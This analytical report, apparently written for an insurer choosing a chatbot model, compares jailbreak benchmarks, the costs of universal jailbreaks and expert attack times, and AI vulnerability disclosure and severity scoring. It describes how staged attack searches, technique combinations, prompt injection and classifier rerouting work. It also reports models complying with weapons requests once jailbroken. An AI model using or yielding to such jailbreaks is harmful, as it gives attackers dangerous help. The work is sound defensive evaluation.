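A true unsafe rate of −42% is impossible. MLCommons did not publish this calculation, but it uses only published figures. Even if every response had been safe, a judge with a 37.9% false alarm rate would have flagged 37.9% of them, about twice as many as it did. The judge's false alarm rate in the benchmark itself must therefore have been lower, at most 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack.

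The most likely explanation is that the labelled responses were harder to judge than the benchmark's own. MLCommons collected 859 labelled responses from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models. A flat refusal is easy to classify, and the benchmark's own responses may have included far more of them. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but each of the rest had only one labeller.

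The models' true violation rate can't be calculated from the measured 18.65% without the right error rates for the judge. If the judge missed 16.4% of violations and raised no false alarms, the true rate under attack was 22.3%. With the same miss rate, the true rate was 11.8% if the judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses, and zero if it wrongly flagged 18.65% of them. MLCommons warns readers not to treat its unsafe rates as precise, and the insurer should not multiply 18.65% by its number of hostile customers to predict violations.

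The resilience gap holds up better, because some of the judge's errors cancel out. If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

With a miss rate of 16.4% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the true gap would be 7.57 / 0.736, or 10.3 points. Error rates that are the same for plain requests and jailbreaks make the gap look smaller than it is, but they can't create a gap where none exists. The rates probably differ, though. MLCommons found responses to jailbreaks harder to judge than responses to plain requests, and if a judge raises more false alarms on responses to jailbreaks, the results will show a gap even when there is none.

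Deployers also can't use the measured gap to tell whether models are improving from one release of the benchmark to the next. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack in version 0.5, and that the average gap was 19.81 points. The gap has since fallen to 7.57, but MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions. For version 1.1 it plans a new judge and a larger set of labelled responses, which should make the figures more accurate but will also make them harder to compare with today's.

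### The cost of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI tested closed models, the kind the insurer is likely to rent. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their providers' ordinary developer interfaces. It combined 67 known techniques, most of them public, into 1,500 attacks. A program drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

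FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and continued only if the attack succeeded on at least half of them. The attack then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests before FAR.AI tried it on all 72.

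| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |
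| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every domain |

The headline figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so it must have spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 to find 63 of them. An attacker needs only one, and FAR.AI therefore also estimated how much someone would spend before the first success:

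expected cost = price per try × tries per attack × attacks tested before one works × allowance for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tests each attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the rest on 95 more requests to check that they are reliable. Suppose each try costs two cents and one attack in ten passes the first check. The average attack then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries and costs 35 cents. If one attack in 100 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker will spend about $35 to find one.

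The least convincing part of the formula is its allowance for near-duplicates, which raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble each other. Someone who draws attacks at random should take as long to hit one of ten variations on a single trick as one of ten unrelated tricks, because both sets make up the same share of the pool. Ten unrelated weaknesses would be harder for the provider to fix, but that is separate from how long an attacker takes to find one.

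The ranking of the models doesn't depend on such details. When FAR.AI varied the main settings of the formula, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a jailbreak for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5 at $24 and calls this the model's weakest domain. Under the longer formula, the cost for cyberattacks is $206, more than in the other three domains where Grok 4.5 was broken. The announcement also says the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, but FAR.AI's full results contain no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

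For the models it couldn't break, FAR.AI used the rule of three to estimate from 1,000 random attacks with no successes that the share of working attacks is below about 0.3%. It converted that limit into a minimum cost of $14,200. The minimum is the same for every model and domain in which FAR.AI found no working attack, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The techniques can also be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a share of 0.3% could still mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

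FAR.AI's judge tends to miss successful attacks. Five FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses. Against their labels, the judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe responses but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just count as universal. In biology the judge missed a third, so the same attack would score about 67% and would not count. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But its failure to find any for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The zero counts for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more believable, since the staff found no real jailbreaks among 200 responses from two earlier Claude and GPT models.

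Some of this resistance comes from filters that reject a request before the model responds. When FAR.AI sent its requests without a jailbreak, the filters on Fable 5 rejected all of them. The filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rejected at least 80% of the biology requests and none of the cyber requests. Biology was also the only domain in which neither model had a universal jailbreak. Filters don't explain all of the resistance, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the chemistry attacks even though its filters rejected hardly any plain chemistry requests.

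FAR.AI also proposes a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably make the model give practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Several providers already use the defences it requires. FAR.AI suggests that governments could demand it when they buy AI systems, and insurers could too. Passing would be weak evidence of security, partly because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Failing is more informative because it means that competitors already stop attacks that the model's provider doesn't.

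These results date from July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. FAR.AI intends to keep adding new models, and its one comparison of two Grok versions shows why the insurer should wait for their results. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other domains.

### Hours of expert work

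The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures security by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The contrast Davies described between ten minutes and seven hours comes from this report. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the comparison is fairer than most. The institute's universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

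The time an expert takes to jailbreak a model captures something a fixed set of attacks can't, because a person notices why an attempt failed and changes the next one. But one expert's time on one model is a single measurement, and luck plays a large part in it. If the expert has the same chance of success in every minute, a time of seven hours is consistent with a true average from about two hours to about 280, and a time of ten minutes is consistent with an average of up to six and a half hours. On that rough assumption, the 40-fold difference between the two models is only just large enough to rule out chance.

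The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that the institute had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to a discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

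FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the institute's results, because OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute's tests and FAR.AI did not adapt its attacks to the model. Together, the results show that a minimum of $14,200 is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would need to spend, since six hours of expert work at $200 an hour would cost $1,200.

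Attackers may also need less of that expertise than before. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left this technique out of its own test because it requires a long search against each model. Once software can do the searching, counting hours of expert work will overstate the effort an attacker needs.

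The insurer can't use the UK AI Security Institute's times to choose a model, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models it compares. But two of the report's findings should affect the choice. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect relationship), so paying for a more capable model doesn't guarantee a safer one. It also found that some models complied with certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

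Davies adds that the institute found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Much of that difference comes from attacks that need the weights, such as cheaply removing a model's trained refusals. Customers of the insurer's chatbot can only send it messages, so they couldn't do this to the insurer's copy. But they could download the same model and practise attacks on their own computers without risking a suspended account.

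### A proposed reporting standard

None of these tests measures over-refusal. A model that refused every request would have an excellent unsafe rate and be very expensive to break, but it would be useless to the insurer's customers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that providers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, together with the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block.

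Providers would also report how easily attackers can get round the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. Performance matters because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. FAR.AI checks whether a response is relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether it is correct, so a jailbreak that produces a detailed but wrong answer about nerve agents could count as a success.

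GovAI's most useful recommendation for deployers is that providers report results for each major way a model is deployed. For a model like Mythos 5, that would mean separate results for the restricted version and for Fable 5. GovAI also recommends that providers explain how safeguards will get stricter as models become more dangerous, and how they reassess those safeguards when a new weakness is found. The remaining recommendations are about giving vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight to compensate.

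GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for a whole deployment, including access controls and monitoring, into a judgment about which kinds of attacker it can withstand. The insurer could use something similar, since an opportunistic policyholder and an organised fraud ring require different defences. But a single level would hide whether the protection comes from the model or from the provider's monitoring, and a deployer that keeps its own logs may not have the same monitoring. The framework is still preliminary and covers only biology.

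### Which scale helps the insurer

The table compares the three scales on the points that matter most for a customer chatbot.

| | Rates with and without attack | Cost of a universal jailbreak | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open-weight models, named | Seven closed models, named | Leading models, mostly unnamed |
| Subjects | Eleven, including non-violent crime and privacy | Weapons and cyberattacks | Mainly biological misuse and cyberattacks |
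| Attacker | Sends one prepared message | Sends prepared messages, some with follow-ups | Adapts to the model's responses |
| Main weakness | The judge's errors | No adaptive attacks | One or two measurements per model |

FAR.AI's results are the only ones here that compare by name the main closed models the insurer could rent. They concern weapons and cyberattacks, while the insurer expects fraud and snooping. FAR.AI argues that a model with weak safeguards in these areas is probably weak elsewhere too, because developers have put the most effort into biology and cyber. That is reasonable, but a good result doesn't show that a model's other safeguards are strong, since a provider can protect a few catastrophic subjects very well and leave ordinary ones almost open. The insurer could reasonably use the leaderboard to rule out Grok 4.5, but it shouldn't choose Fable 5 because of its zero.

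MLCommons tests the right subjects, but on models the insurer may not want. An insurer willing to run an open-weight model would still get only its overall grade and resilience gap, because MLCommons is withholding each model's results by hazard until it can publish margins of error. The overall grade gives hate speech and weapons the same weight as privacy. Results for a company's open model are also a poor guide to its closed ones. Google's Gemma 4 31B did better under attack than when it wasn't attacked in MLCommons's test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had hundreds of universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test.

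Other rankings include closed models. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5 Labs, recently listed Claude Sonnet 5 first with a score of 98.00, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 with 94.61 and Grok 4.7 High with 93.31. F5 Labs used a different test from FAR.AI's and a newer version of Grok, which may explain why Grok's third place looks surprising beside FAR.AI's results. Before relying on a score like this, the insurer should find out which harmful requests the test used and who judged the responses.

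None of the three scales covers prompt injection, so they don't measure attacks like the doctored repair estimate. For customers who attack the chatbot directly, the most useful outside test would run MLCommons's prompts about everyday hazards on the closed models that deployers rent. MLCommons says it has left those models out so far because it wants to control who keeps its private prompts, and because providers' terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. Providers could remove both obstacles by granting permission and agreeing to delete the prompts. MLCommons plans to test closed models in later versions and to offer its benchmark as a service, so a provider that wanted to show deployers how its model handles fraud and privacy could soon commission the test.

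## What software vulnerability disclosure offers as a model

Outside tests describe a model as it was on the day of the test. If somebody finds a new jailbreak a week later, the insurer has to hear about it, judge how serious it is and work out whether its own chatbot is affected. Businesses have dealt with flaws in ordinary software for decades, and the software industry has a system for telling them about new ones. Much of that system assumes that a flaw is either present or absent, which is rarely true of a jailbreak.

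### How a business learns of a software flaw

Most business software contains components that other people wrote. The insurer might buy its claims portal from a company that used a free logging library. If the library has a flaw, the portal probably has it too, and perhaps nobody at the insurer has heard of the library.

Many businesses were in this position in December 2021 because of Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. Log4j acted on certain expressions in the text it recorded, and an attacker could use these expressions to make it download and run a program. Programs log many kinds of text, so an attacker might only have had to type one into a login form.

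The flaw was listed as CVE-2021-44228 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. The research organisation MITRE maintains the catalogue with backing from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. With this number, the insurer, its software supplier and the maker of its security scanner could be sure they were all talking about the same flaw.

Log4Shell also had a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much damage follows. It scored 10 because an attacker could exploit it over the internet, without an account or help from any user, and then take over the machine.

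The insurer needed a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components and their versions, to find out whether it had the Log4j 2 library. The flaw was in versions up to 2.14.1. If the claims portal's SBOM listed one of those versions, the insurer would know within minutes that it might be vulnerable.

A product can contain a flawed library and still be safe. For example, programs that used only the log4j-api part of Log4j 2 were not at risk from the Log4Shell flaw. Suppliers can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives a product one of four statuses for a given flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement includes a reason and saves the customer from making an unnecessary repair.

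The last step is the fix. Log4j's developers released version 2.15.0, discovered that it left a gap in some configurations, gave the gap its own CVE number and closed it in version 2.16.0 a few days later. The insurer could tell from its Log4j version number which fixes it had.

The real response was much messier than this. Few businesses had SBOMs in 2021 and VEX was brand new, so security staff spent weeks searching servers by hand and reading suppliers' web pages, though at least they were all searching for the same thing.

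### Why jailbreaks fit the system badly

Log4Shell resembled prompt injection in that the Log4j library treated text from untrusted sources as instructions. Log4j's developers could find the feature responsible and remove it, but nobody can yet do that with a language model, so there is no single defect for a jailbreak's CVE entry to describe. The entry could list a particular prompt or technique, but attackers can reword the prompt and combine techniques in millions of ways.

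CVSS is poorly suited to attacks that succeed only some of the time. In version 3.1, which was used to score Log4Shell, an attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high complexity otherwise. A jailbreak that works on 1% of tries and one that works on 40% would probably both have high complexity, although the insurer would treat them very differently.

CVSS also counts only damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, so a flaw that affects none of them scores 0 however easy it is to exploit. A jailbreak that gets the insurer's chatbot to explain how to fake a whiplash claim would score 0 for this reason. CVSS works reasonably well when a jailbreak gets the chatbot to reveal a neighbour's claim, because that is a breach of confidentiality.

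A component list is useful when a name and version identify exactly what the product contains. They do this for downloaded weights, because the file stays the same until the insurer replaces it, but they may not for a hosted model. Claude Fable 5, for example, had one set of classifiers when Anthropic released it in June 2026 and a stricter set three weeks later, under the same name.

A provider can protect all its customers at once with a change on its servers, whereas every business with Log4j had to install the update itself, and some took years. But the insurer won't know about the change unless the provider announces it. The insurer also can't delay the change until it has tested its chatbot, or reverse it if the chatbot starts refusing honest customers.

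A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a vulnerability affects a product. But jailbreak success rates depend so much on the system prompt that a provider could truthfully report that a jailbreak rarely works on its model, even though the same jailbreak works on most requests in one customer's product.

It is also hard to know which other models have the weakness. Log4j's developers could list the flawed versions of their own library, but when a jailbreak works on one company's model, somebody has to try it on a competitor's to find out whether it works there too.

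Finally, a fix for a jailbreak is usually partial. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but a persistent attacker could still get past it. Anthropic adds that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Describing a jailbreak as "fixed" therefore means saying how often it still works and how harmful the resulting responses are, which a version number can't show.

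### Whether jailbreaks should have CVE numbers

OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but jailbreaks don't qualify under its November 2025 policy, for two reasons (OpenAI, 2025). First, the policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour or content, and names jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as examples. Second, OpenAI generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, so even a conventional security hole in ChatGPT's servers would normally not get one. The numbers are mainly for software that OpenAI distributes, including cases where users have to do something, such as install an update.

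This makes sense if a CVE entry is meant to get people to install updates, because once OpenAI has repaired its own servers, its customers have nothing to install. But a deployer may still have plenty to do after a serious jailbreak. The insurer could search its logs for customers who had used the technique, check whether its own filter catches it, or block the chatbot's access to the claims records for a few days.

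OpenAI's policy could be read as either including or excluding prompt injection. It covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of data, and a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out private files compromises confidentiality. But the policy excludes model behaviour, and the agent sends the files because of how the model behaves.

NVIDIA thinks models should almost never get CVE numbers. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both questions is nearly always no. It allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, because users can then identify the bad file and replace it.

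On the second question, NVIDIA is right about entries that only record that a model can be jailbroken, because every model would have one and nobody could act on it. But a narrower entry could pass the test. For example, the Fable 5 jailbreak was one technique against one product, and Anthropic released a targeted fix on a known date. Chang and colleagues found that separately pretrained models break on different jailbreaks, which also suggests that some weaknesses are specific to particular models.

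The first question is less fair than it looks, because if a jailbroken model counts as working normally, as NVIDIA argues, almost no output could ever count as a failure. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and advertise the results, so refusing is one of the functions customers pay for. NVIDIA also releases its own models, and would be responsible for fewer entries if the application were always blamed.

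The CVE catalogue may still be the wrong place for jailbreaks, because its definitions presuppose that a flaw has a patch and its users expect one. But deployers would benefit from a shared identifier for each jailbreak. If a filter company promises that its product blocks a jailbreak and the provider announces that it has fixed one, an insurer currently has no easy way to tell whether they mean the same jailbreak.

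### A public notice about two jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected reports of software flaws since 1988 and coordinates fixes among the companies involved. In April 2025 it tried to handle jailbreaks the same way, publishing a notice about two that worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording.

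The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) has a reference number, VU#667211, but no CVE number. One jailbreak relied on fictional scenarios and worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other worked on all but Meta AI. The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought an attack was more likely because they worked almost everywhere.

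CERT/CC told five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the notice on 25 April. Most had 50 days' warning, and X had 17. The notice includes a general statement that various companies had responded and changed their services, but in the individual company entries, only DeepSeek has a statement. The entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X give the status "unknown" and record no reply.

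DeepSeek's entry gives its status for the fictional-scenario jailbreak as "not affected", although CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak works. In its statement, the company accepted that the technique was a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denied that it was an architectural vulnerability. In a VEX statement, "not affected" means that customers don't need to do anything. DeepSeek apparently used it because it defines a vulnerability differently, so a deployer who read only the status would draw the wrong conclusion.

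Microsoft had built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so it was in a similar position to the insurer. The notice lists Copilot among the vulnerable services but has no entry for Microsoft.

The insurer could have done very little with this notice. It gives no model versions, success rates or repair dates, and it does not specify whether the jailbreaks worked through the developer interfaces that businesses use or only in the consumer apps. Still, CERT/CC passed findings from two outsiders to seven companies and published a dated record.

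### What happened to Claude Fable 5's customers

If the insurer had moved its chatbot to Fable 5 on the day of its release, 9 June 2026, it would have had the model for three days.

On Friday 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic had to keep both models from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off access for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

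The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from identifying. Anthropic described this as routine defensive work that much weaker models could also do. None of this involved answering questions about insurance.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the insurer could have moved its chatbot to the older Claude Opus 4.8. That would have been easy if its engineers had kept a tested system prompt and filter settings for that model. Otherwise they would have spent the weekend deciding whether to run the chatbot untested or take it offline.

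On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", so businesses that rented the model through those platforms had to wait longer, without knowing how long. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to a single filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

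After the model came back, its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, Anthropic notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The insurer would hardly have noticed a difference in a claims chatbot, but its software team might have noticed one if it used Fable 5 to write code.

This rerouting could also have made a different attack more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's coding tests, prompt injections succeeded 0.41% of the time against the model behind Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Suppose the stricter filter raised the share of requests going to Opus 4.8 from 5% to 10%, and injections were spread evenly over all requests. The average success rate would rise from:

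0.95 × 0.41% + 0.05 × 2.09% = 0.49%

to:

0.90 × 0.41% + 0.10 × 2.09% = 0.58%

The 10% figure is hypothetical and the increase is small. But fixing one weakness can affect another, and a deployer that knows only that the jailbreak has been fixed wouldn't think to check.

For most businesses, the jailbreak itself probably did no harm. The losses came from the suspension and, for some, from the stricter filter afterwards.

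### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic evidently disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic responded in July with a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

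Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One technique works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
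| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It is public, or might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The sum of the four scores determines the provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

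Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the scale works. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The jailbreak would provide a real capability gain and get a higher level. If the model did the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw, and the level would drop to CJS-0.

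A CJS level therefore needs a date. A software flaw's CVSS base score doesn't depend on what other tools can do, but a CJS level can fall because a competitor has released a better model. It can also rise if a secret technique leaks, because the technique's discoverability score then goes from zero to the maximum. This gives a provider some reason to be careful about what it puts in a notice.

Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and zero on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first might let an expert attack a single important system, while the second might be a well-known trick that helps beginners a little. Assessors can raise the first one's level, but then the result depends on their judgment rather than on the sum.

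The score accounts for a jailbreak's success rate mainly through its rating for ease of weaponisation, which is lower if the jailbreak needs many retries. A severity level therefore can't replace the success rate itself.

If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. Yet it led to an 18-day suspension. A published scale might have given the two sides something more definite to argue about, but the government would still have had to trust a score from the company whose product was in question. Outsiders can check this particular judgment fairly easily, since anyone with the report could try the same task on other models.

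0DIN, the bug-bounty business, has a formula that measures something quite different. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and harmful subjects on which the technique works, and fidelity reflects the quality of the responses. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95.

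Scores like this are useful to someone watching the whole industry, but the insurer uses only one model. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject, but only on that model, would count as affecting one of five vendors and one of ten models, and would score 6.65. That is lower than 0DIN's example, although this jailbreak would be much more dangerous to the insurer.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. The bigger change is that the proposal comes from a body that includes several competitors. If they all adopt it, the insurer could compare a "high" from one provider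 with a "high" from another. But the people assigning the grades may still work for the provider.

Even with an agreed score, a deployer still has to decide what to do. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a flaw's score for its own systems, but Anthropic's draft has no such step. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also discusses lessons from two systems that security teams use alongside CVSS. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. SSVC is a decision tree that takes account of how much an organisation depends on the vulnerable system and ends in a decision, such as acting at once or waiting for the next routine update. Something like SSVC would suit the insurer best. The insurer could leave most jailbreaks until Monday if its chatbot can only quote the policy handbook, but it might have to switch off a tool the same night if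 the chatbot can change bank details.

### What notice would have helped

Anthropic could have told its customers in advance which model to fall back on if Fable 5 became unavailable, even though it couldn't have warned them about an order that took effect immediately. Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice because some requests to Fable 5 already went to it, and the insurer could have tested it before launch.

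Once the suspension began, the insurer had to decide whether anyone might have used the jailbreak against its own chatbot. A few sentences from Anthropic would have been enough: "The reported technique gets Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. We have no evidence that it helps with other kinds of misuse. If your product doesn't handle code, you don't need to search your logs." This is close to a VEX statement, and it doesn't reveal how the technique works. Anthropic would have had to test the technique on other subjects before saying this, because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards in one area can sometimes be adapted to another.

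Notice of the new filter would have been even more useful. On 30 June, the day before the model came back, Anthropic announced that the filter would flag more harmless coding requests, but it gave no figure for the increase. A software team would want to know the share of harmless requests flagged before and after the change, ideally for the kind of work the team does. Most teams would have put up with an increase from 1% to 2%, but some would have stayed on another model if the share had risen to 15%.

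A date or version number for the safeguards would also help. The insurer may have tested its chatbot on 10 June and recorded the result under "Claude Fable 5". By July the safeguards had changed, and the result no longer described the system in use. With a separate version number for the classifiers, the insurer could see that it had to test again. A provider that adjusts its classifiers every few days might find it impractical to send notices for every change, and its customers would soon stop reading them. The provider could number every change but send notices only for those that noticeably alter what the system blocks.

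When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts", share the new safeguards with the government for independent testing, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It made no similar promise to deployers in the announcement, although it hopes that a shared severity scale will help developers explain risks to "government and industry partners". A contract could still oblige a provider to notify its customers.

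### Where reports from outside researchers go

Amazon is a large company with close ties to Anthropic, and its report quickly reached the government. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may struggle to reach anyone. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described the channels that existed in August. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit from better channels, but they also know the current ones firsthand.

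| Company and subject | Channel | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bug-bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Open reporting programme | No payment or non-disclosure agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug-bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
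| Google | Feedback button and legal form in the product | No acknowledgement from the button; no guarantee of action from the form |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Jailbreaks are outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None described | Jailbreaks are outside the scope of disclosure programmes |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. OpenAI, by contrast, aims to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days. One unanswered email doesn't prove that xAI has a policy of ignoring reports, but a finding this serious deserved a reply.

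Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silences, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and an overworked safety team would explain the silence equally well.

The non-disclosure agreements matter more to the insurer. Participants in Anthropic's programme on weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without permission, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. There are good reasons for secrecy while a jailbreak still works, but they are much weaker once it is fixed. Software researchers have traditionally been free to publish after an embargo of a few months. Under the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, deployers may never learn that their model had a universal jailbreak, and a researcher may not be free to warn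 a second provider whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's programme for cyberattacks is much closer to the software tradition. Anyone can submit a report, and researchers can also alert other companies whose models have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the open programme after the Fable 5 suspension. If they are right, providers could open their other programmes too, but have had less reason to.

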